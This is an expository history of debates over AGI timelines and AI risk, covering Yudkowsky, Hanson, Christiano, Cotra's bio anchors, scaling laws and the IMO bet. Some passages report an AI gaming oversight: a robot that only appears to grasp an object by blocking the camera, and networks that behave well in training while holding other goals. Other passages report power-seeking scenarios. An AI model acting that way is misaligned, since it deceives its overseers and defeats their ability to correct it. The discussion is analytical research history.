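If a weight is 2.0, the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 1.98. After many such updates to every weight, the network may work very well, although nobody has written the rules it follows.

Deep learning changes how an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky's seed AI would read and rewrite its own source code. A neural network's source code is short and gives little information about what the network can do. Its abilities are in its weights, millions of numbers that are as hard for a machine to interpret as for a person. To get a better network, developers usually train another one, which takes time and a lot of computing power. Rapid self-improvement therefore looks harder than it did for a seed AI. But a company could build a very capable system long before anyone understood intelligence.

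Deep learning also changed the safety problem. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had written about machines with an explicit goal, which designers would have to state correctly. Nobody can read a trained network's goal by inspecting it. Developers can only reward the behaviour they want, and the network may have learned something else that earned the same reward. But developers no longer have to list everything people care about, because a network can use examples to learn a concept that nobody could define.

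### Photographs and Atari games

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network had 60 million weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics cards made for video games. With five guesses per photograph, the Toronto network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

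Computer vision researchers switched to deep learning within a few years, but people who wrote about AGI reacted less. Legg already expected human-level AI in the 2020s and kept that forecast. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* still treated neural networks as one approach among several.

DeepMind's Atari player, first described in 2013, was closer to what people meant by general intelligence. It received only the screen's pixels and the score, and learned by trial and error which moves earned points. In the fuller results of 2015, the same design reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. But it had to learn each game separately, and it scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

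Yudkowsky later counted the Atari player as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky (2016) pointed out in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that one DeepMind team had applied a design insight across the games without needing experts on each one, and that no market had developed in which companies sold one another game-playing modules.

### AlphaGo

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that programs for the board game Go were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Less than two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

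AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. It learned first from human games and then by playing itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The Metaculus forecast that a Go program would beat a professional rose from 30% before that match to 90% afterwards. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

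During AlphaGo's match against Lee, Yudkowsky argued that capability could jump when a company put money and computers behind a good idea, since AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months. He added that DeepMind had jumped past its competitors without buying parts from them. In 2008, Hanson had said that AI companies didn't trade with each other because AI was still terrible. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI had since improved and the companies still weren't trading.

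Yudkowsky also argued that an AI spends very little time at roughly human level. AlphaGo, he joked, had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January". After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the result surprised him and partly invalidated what he had written. He said machines might be superhuman but still have weaknesses people can exploit for longer than he had thought. Later evidence supports this correction. In 2022 researchers found a strategy that reliably beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and the next year a strong amateur used it to win 14 games out of 15.

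Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* (2016) that a Go program resembles a single product, while AGI would have to do almost every mental task in an economy. He argued that a small team with a secret idea can transform one product, but a nation's output grows much more steadily because it adds up the work of many firms, and no single innovation changes the total much. He expected AGI to improve more like a nation's output, and said that anyone who thought AI software was an exception should collect data on many projects and show that its big improvements were unusually large and general.

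A reader supplied a small amount of such data, about the program that had recently beaten the best human players at Arimaa, another board game. The program had improved over the previous year by about 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A lead that size means scoring about 91% against the older version. Two changes contributed about 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest. This fits Hanson's account of ordinary software, though it is only one program.

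### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It used one network and learned entirely by playing against itself, starting from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero's success as further evidence against Hanson, who had expected accumulated knowledge to slow down any single project. DeepMind's program improved when it discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky had mostly relied on self-improvement to argue for a sudden takeoff, but this program surpassed humans very quickly without redesigning itself. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted this, and that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo's speed. He wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's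 position than his own view was.

Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and thought its discovery gave little evidence about whether a few such tools would be enough for AGI. He argued that large software systems combine simple tools in complicated ways, and that most of the work of building them goes into the details. He thought that at past rates of progress, averaged over all kinds of tasks, human-level AI might take centuries. He conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

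The three days are less impressive than they sound. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in that time, thinking for about 0.4 seconds per move. At about 200 moves a game, the total thinking time is

4.9 million × 200 × 0.4 seconds ≈ 390 million seconds, or about 4,500 days

To play 4.9 million games in three days, DeepMind had to run roughly 1,500 copies of the program at once. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years. The program could use practice in place of human knowledge because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody can simulate millions of attempts at running a company or curing a disease. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, and asked Hanson's side to state openly that it relied on the real world being hard to learn.

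AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that human expertise can be less of an obstacle than Hanson expected, at least where a system can easily get a lot of practice, but weak evidence that one project could overtake the whole economy. Readers of the exchange suggested a better test, which was whether AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complicated.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needed to begin generalising. In his view, this made fast progress without self-improvement more likely. It also made it more plausible to him that AI would stay for a while at an interesting level below superintelligence, a possibility he had previously given little thought.

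### "No fire alarm"

In the same month, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm both warns people of a fire and lets them leave without looking foolish. He thought nothing would play that role for AGI, so people who waited for general agreement that it was close would wait too long.

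Yudkowsky supported this with cases in which inventors misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi thought a uranium chain reaction was probably impossible three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky concluded that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted him as saying that people could either act despite the uncertainty or wait until it was too late to help much.

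One reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, had collected evidence for this the year before. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, so 59% of the sample predicted it too early.

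Muehlhauser's history therefore supports part of Yudkowsky's argument and weakens the rest. Experts have had a poor sense of how far away AGI is, but they have erred in both directions, so their sense that it is far off isn't a sign that it is near. Yudkowsky also picked his examples from technologies that did arrive, and he could have found many inventors who were too optimistic about technologies that didn't.

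The essay describes a better test, which Yudkowsky tried on a panel of AI experts at a conference in 2017. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. Experts who had talked easily about what AI couldn't do in thirty years found this hard to answer. After a silence, one chose Winograd schemas, questions that require a reader to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in two years. The prediction was correct. The best systems were at about 70% in early 2019, though they passed 90% before the end of the year.

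In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as safe self-driving cars that would show AGI was getting closer. A critic replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that canaries only help if they come well before AGI. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities without causing much alarm about AGI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, came closer to being a fire alarm because it made worrying about AI in public respectable, though people still disagreed about how close AGI was.

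### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano had worked with MIRI's researchers but reached very different conclusions. In his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*, he argued that people might build AGI by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AGI. He thought safety researchers should work on this case first, because they already knew roughly what the systems would look like and could run experiments on them. He also considered the work urgent, because if prosaic AGI was possible, it might arrive soon.

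A 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind shows the approach. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. One network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward for the network controlling the robot. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

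Yudkowsky had warned that leaving anything out of a wish could be fatal. With this method, nobody had to write the wish down, but the system was rewarded for whatever looked right to the person watching. In another task, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People could spot this failure and correct it. Much of Christiano's later work was about how people could judge systems when such failures were hidden from them.

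*Takeoff Speeds* (2018), by Christiano, made the dispute about takeoff measurable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The table compares two imaginary worlds that start with output of 100 and growth of 3% a year. In the gradual world, each year's growth rate is 1.5 times the previous year's. In the sudden world, growth stays at 3% for nine years and then jumps to 150%.

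| End of year | Growth that year (gradual) | Output (gradual) | Growth that year (sudden) | Output (sudden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 115 | 3% | 109 |
| 7 | 34% | 240 | 3% | 123 |
| 9 | 77% | 642 | 3% | 130 |
| 10 | 115% | 1,383 | 150% | 326 |

The gradual world has a slow takeoff because its output more than doubles over four years, from the end of year 3 to the end of year 7, before it first doubles within a single year, in year 10. The sudden world has a fast takeoff because no four-year doubling comes before its one-year doubling. The word "slow" is misleading, because by year 7 the gradual world has changed enormously while the sudden one still looks normal. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should expect AI to have large effects earlier.

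Christiano thought slow takeoff was more likely because someone would probably build a slightly worse but still very valuable AI before anyone built one that was extremely good at research. Yudkowsky's usual counterexample was the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies would be working on every useful ability as hard as they could. Yudkowsky later argued that AlphaGo should have surprised someone with Christiano's views, and Christiano disagreed. A jump in Go ability fits his view fairly well, since few people had invested much in Go programs before DeepMind did.

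In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that world output is a poor warning sign if an AI can become dangerous before it has made much money. A system that could take over the world might do so while economic growth was still 3%.

### Funders and institutions

Most of the people who changed the field's reputation were outside the debate about takeoff. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research. The letter didn't mention extinction or a date for AGI, so we can infer only that the signatories thought the research was worthwhile.

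Machine learning researchers also began to work on the problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess to avoid seeing it. Such failures could happen in systems that were already feasible, and researchers could study them without taking a position on superintelligence.

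Holden Karnofsky's change of mind had the largest financial consequences. In 2012 he had advised against giving money to the Singularity Institute. In May 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He defined this as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is a different threshold from AGI. The 10% was a minimum rather than his best guess. He held it with what he called moderate robustness, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He considered a 10% chance enough to justify funding work on the risks because he thought very few people were working on them.

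Karnofsky had consulted technical advisers including Amodei and Christiano. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that both men worked there and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. They knew far more about machine learning than he did, so it was sensible to listen to them, but his estimate and theirs shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Christiano wanted to make the existing method safe, but MIRI responded to the same results by hoping to find a better one before AGI arrived. In 2017 it reported that its staff now expected AGI somewhat sooner. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would now look for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than neural networks. It would also keep most of its findings private by default, in case they helped someone build AGI faster. In 2020 MIRI said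 that the new research had made too little progress and that it would look for other plans.

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, who had started the debate about nanotechnology in 1986, published *Reframing Superintelligence* at FHI in 2019. He thought people had been wrong to imagine superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. AI companies build systems for particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and each system finishes a limited job with limited resources. Drexler expected companies to keep building such systems until these services could together perform any task, including developing new services.

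AI could still improve AI very quickly under this account. One service might propose new network designs, another might test them, and a third might check the results for errors, while people chose what to develop. No system would need to rewrite itself or have survival as a goal. Drexler had similarly argued in 2004 that factories could make more factories without any machine that copied itself.

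Drexler's account fitted the AI of 2019 much better than the idea of a seed AI did. Critics such as Richard Ngo, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that this would last. They argued that a single system that understands a whole project may do better than many narrow ones that pass work to each other, and that customers want systems that act without asking permission at every step. Drexler accepted that people could build dangerous agents, and that services would help them do it. He argued that nobody needed to, and that a world already full of highly capable services would be better prepared to deal with such an agent.

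### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, thought people had accepted the arguments in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays with too little scrutiny. He explained why in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He supported more work on AI safety but was uneasy that people were changing careers and giving millions of dollars because of arguments that few sceptics had examined in detail.

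Many of the classic scenarios involve one system that suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else. Garfinkel saw little reason to expect this. If abilities improve gradually, the first AI that can do everything a person can will appear in a world already full of very capable systems. Serious safety problems should show up earlier as smaller failures, giving people time to respond. He admitted that warning isn't always enough, citing climate change as an example.

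He also questioned the claim that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face recognisable, yet networks learn to recognise faces. He distrusted arguments based on the claim that most possible AIs would be dangerous. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, there are about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, and only one has them all closed. Planes still fly with their windows closed, because engineers don't choose the arrangement at random. Similarly, the risk from AI depends on whether the process that produces it tends towards safe designs.

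*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had already given a reason to doubt that training reliably produces safe systems. Training selects networks for how they behave during training, so a network with the goals its developers intended will do well, but so will one that has other goals and has worked out that it should behave for now. Developers can't yet tell which kind they have. Hubinger's group had no example, however, of a network that deceived its developers in this way. The comparison with faces also has a gap, since a machine can learn what people prefer without caring about it.

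Christiano had also described how things could go wrong without a sudden jump. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as higher profits or lower reported crime. The targets gradually diverge from what people want, and by then nobody can easily take the decisions back. Garfinkel found some of these newer arguments more plausible than the old ones, but complained that they amounted to a few blog posts. In September 2020, Ngo published a longer version of the case, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, which didn't depend on a sudden jump by one system. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy set out another version in 2021, premise by premise, so that readers could put their own probability on each step.

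## Large language models and shorter timelines (2020–2022)

When Christiano argued in 2016 that people might reach AGI by scaling up existing methods, he had little direct evidence. OpenAI provided some in 2020, when its researchers showed that language models improve predictably as they grow. They then built a model a hundred times larger than their previous one, and it could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Over the next two years, many people in the community brought their timelines forward, and several published estimates of the risk.

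### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. Its "loss" is higher when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and measured how the loss fell as they added data, computation and parameters (another name for a network's weights). Each relationship followed a simple curve, as long as the other two factors weren't holding the model back. For computation it was roughly

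loss ∝ computation^−0.05

Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference within a wide range.

This scaling trend weakened the case that progress would depend on new insights into intelligence. A company could now estimate in advance how much it could reduce a model's loss just by spending more. But the returns diminish, since each further 11% reduction costs ten times as much as the one before. The curve also doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a given loss.

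GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, tested the trend on a much larger scale. Its design was very similar to that of GPT-2 from the year before, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Its loss was close to the prediction, but most people were more impressed by what the model could do. A user could type in a few examples of a task, such as translations or sums, and GPT-3 would often do the next one correctly with no further training.

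GPT-3's arithmetic shows why the loss is a poor guide to particular skills. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, but two-digit addition improved abruptly. Smaller versions mostly failed, a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half the sums right, and the full model was almost perfect. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that still larger networks might keep gaining abilities until they matched people, an idea he called the scaling hypothesis. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-3 made up facts and contradicted itself within a few paragraphs. The results showed that scaling had not stopped working yet. This is a weaker claim than Branwen's, but still a good reason to expect AGI sooner than before.

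### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to predict from scaling when "transformative" AI would arrive. She asked when an AI project would be able to afford the computation to train it. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

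Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she started from the brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. Her formula for training it was, in simplified form,

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds are "subjective", meaning that each is the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, at a rate she took mainly from Kaplan's results. The middle term, which she called the horizon length, is how long the model has to act before training can measure whether a small change made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to run a research project.

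If a model needs 10¹⁴ examples that each last 30,000 seconds (about eight hours), training it takes 10¹⁶ × 30,000 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ operations, around a hundred billion times as many as GPT-3 took. Cotra considered every horizon length from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

She therefore combined six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them:

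| Anchor | Median operations to train the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (days to decades) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
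| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total, about three times the number used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher than the brain's total. She reasoned that human inventions are usually much less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if so little computation were enough. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

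The other half of the model estimates how much computation a project can afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that from 2025 the budget for the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The next table shows a simplified version that starts with a budget of $1 billion in 2025, halves both the price of computation and the amount needed every two and a half years, and assumes that the American economy grows by 3% a year.

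| Year | Budget | Operations per dollar | Gain from better algorithms since 2020 | Effective operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4× | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 16× | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 256× | 1.2 × 10³³ |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 4,096× | 8.6 × 10³⁵ |

By 2050 the largest budget exceeds the medians of four anchors, which together have 60% of the weight. Cotra's probability for 2050 was lower, about 47%, because she spread each anchor over a wide range and limited how far algorithms could improve. She gave about 8% for 2030 and 78% for 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

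According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median ranged from 2040 under aggressive assumptions to 2090 under conservative ones.

### From 2050 to 2040

Two years later, Cotra's best guess had moved to the aggressive date. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 her figure for 2036 had been about 15%. The new odds were about three times the old ones:

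(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.05

This means she considered what she had learned since 2020 three times as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2036 as in one that doesn't.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for a transformative model, which had little to do with new AI systems. In 2020 she had imagined that such a model would have to do almost everything a scientist working remotely can do. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough. If people would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers who made the field ten times faster would shorten that to one year. AI research also looked easier to automate than other sciences, because a model can learn from huge amounts of published code and quickly test what it writes. That made long horizons seem less necessary, so she gave more weight to the possibility that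 simply scaling up models like GPT-3 would work.

Progress in deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but didn't, which was another reason to expect shorter timelines. Some benchmark scores also rose faster than forecasters had expected. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on several tests. They expected the best AI system to get about 13% right by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and it got 50%. Cotra also found that her starting figure for how much computation a dollar bought was almost ten times too low.

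A 2022 result from DeepMind slightly favored longer timelines. The company's researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on far more text than usual, and it beat a model four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation. They concluded that a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much data. Cotra had assumed about six times as much, so training a brain-sized model now seemed to require more computation. A reader objected that learning how to train models more efficiently can't make AGI harder to reach. That is right if AGI requires a certain level of performance, but Cotra's model fixed the size of the network by comparing it with the brain, and a network of a fixed size takes more computation to train under the new rule.

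Cotra's revision is a clear case of one person changing her mind, but new evidence about AI explains only part of it. She was unusually frank about the social pressure she faced. For two years, people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too short. Most of her friends already believed in short timelines. She also saw pressure in the other direction, because a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable.

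### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in an imaginary dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had predicted human-level AI for around 2010 by comparing computers with the brain. He got the hardware almost exactly right, and there was no AGI in 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available in each year;
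- how much people know about building minds;
- how much computing power a mind requires, given what people know.

Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph. Yudkowsky thought they knew very little about the second and almost nothing about the third, and that not knowing either one made the date worthless. He expected brains and machines to use computation so differently that you could learn little about the amount in one from the amount in the other. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, like many earlier forecasts.

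He still expected AGI before 2050, because he thought researchers would probably find a better method before anybody could afford the brute-force one. He declined to name a year because he thought a stated probability would be less reliable than his intuition.

Unlike Moravec, Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a mind and not just to run one, and she gave a distribution over more than a dozen orders of magnitude instead of a single figure. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had pointed out and still found the model useful. He argued that if enormous amounts of computation would let people build transformative AI by brute force, the date when they can afford that computation is a rough latest date, and a cleverer method would only bring it forward. This is a good defence of the claim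 that AI could well transform the world this century, but it does little to support 2050 as a best guess, which many people took from the report.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been nearly right about budgets and hardware prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated about 3 times. Over ten years, the gain is about 14 times at Cotra's rate and about 59,000 times at Epoch's. Cotra had based her rate largely on a single study of image recognition, and admitted in the report that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With Epoch's numbers, a later version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

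Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, published *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* in 2022. He changed several of Cotra's assumptions, including the rate of algorithmic progress, and got a median of 2036 for transformative AI.

Yudkowsky was right that knowledge of how to build AI was the hard part to extrapolate, and that 2050 was probably too late. But he had expected a new kind of method to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. As Astral Codex Ten points out, that hasn't happened, and most of the progress since 2020 has come from the larger training runs she predicted.

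### A sceptic joins OpenAI

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008 to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing. In *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay responding to Kurzweil, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He had worked on AI as a student and found the field making exciting progress but nowhere near its goal. He didn't spend time on the subject mainly because researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away.

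In June 2022 Aaronson announced he would take a year's leave from the University of Texas to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. One of his first projects was a way to hide a statistical signal in a model's text so that others could tell a machine had written it. The job didn't commit him to a date for AGI, and he never adopted Yudkowsky's view of the danger. But in a lecture that November he said safety researchers finally had real systems to study and problems whose solutions they could check.

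### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky also debated takeoff in late 2021, in written conversations that MIRI published. Christiano still expected AI to transform the economy over several years before it became capable of taking over. Yudkowsky thought that what systems could do would jump suddenly even while measures such as GPT-3's loss improved smoothly, and that the economy might look fairly normal until very late. Both thought their views should lead to different predictions about the next few years, but they struggled to find any.

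Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. Competitors have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, which usually require original proofs. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal under contest conditions by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its general language models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit. Both models scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

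Yudkowsky won, but this is only modest evidence that he was the better guide to AI progress. He had given the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had considered them equally good guides should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, so they had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The result is even weaker evidence about sudden jumps, because DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold the year before, though they took up to three days on some problems.

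### Multiplying premises

Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), broke the risk into six claims about the period up to 2070. The report concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

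| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
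| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This gave him a total of about 5%. In a note added in May 2022, he raised it to more than 10%, without saying which claims he now found more likely. Modest changes can double the total. Raising his probability for the third claim from 40% to 60% and for the fifth from 40% to 55% would make it 10.6%.

Dividing the argument into steps helps readers find exactly where they disagree, but it can also make the final probability too low. People tend to give each step a middling probability, and six middling probabilities multiply to a small number. A list of steps also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers who had read the argument to fill in their own probabilities, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

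Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a larger group in 2021. He wrote to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and MIRI, and 44 of them answered. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons:

- Because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20%.
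- Because AI systems didn't pursue what the people who deployed them intended. The median answer was 30%.

These estimates are much higher than Carlsmith's original 5%, but the questions had no end date and covered losses less severe than extinction. Everyone Bensinger wrote to had chosen to work on the problem, and fewer than half replied. In the survey Bostrom ran with Müller in 2012 and 2013, respondents gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%. Comparing the two surveys can't show that anybody had become more worried, because the questions and the people were different.

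### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic than most of the people Bensinger surveyed. He later recalled that his probability of doom in the early 2010s was "around the 50% range". On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and had almost no chance of surviving. Since people find it hard to keep working for a tiny chance of success, he suggested they aim instead to die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 earns as much dignity as raising it from a third to a half, because both roughly double the odds.

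Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI Announces New 'Death With Dignity' Strategy" on April Fools' Day 2022, which let readers treat it as a joke if they wanted to. He removed most of the doubt in June with *AGI Ruin*, which set out his reasons for thinking humanity would probably not survive AI. Researchers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so they would have to succeed at the first attempt. He also argued that training doesn't determine what goals a network ends up with, and that nobody could read those goals from its weights. MIRI's own search for a better method had failed. Several AI companies were racing each other, so he thought even a careful one would have little time.

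Christiano replied two weeks later with a long list of agreements and disagreements. Like Yudkowsky, he thought there was a serious chance that AI would permanently take control from humanity. But he argued that people could learn something before the first dangerous attempt by studying similar failures in weaker systems, and he expected AI to help with alignment research well before it could take over. He thought Yudkowsky had given good reasons for concern but far too little argument for near certainty.

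### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who had criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in 2020, advised readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI for a long time. He was most worried about newcomers. "Death with Dignity" had frightened many readers although it contained hardly any new arguments, which suggested to Garfinkel that they were reacting to its author. He himself put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits.

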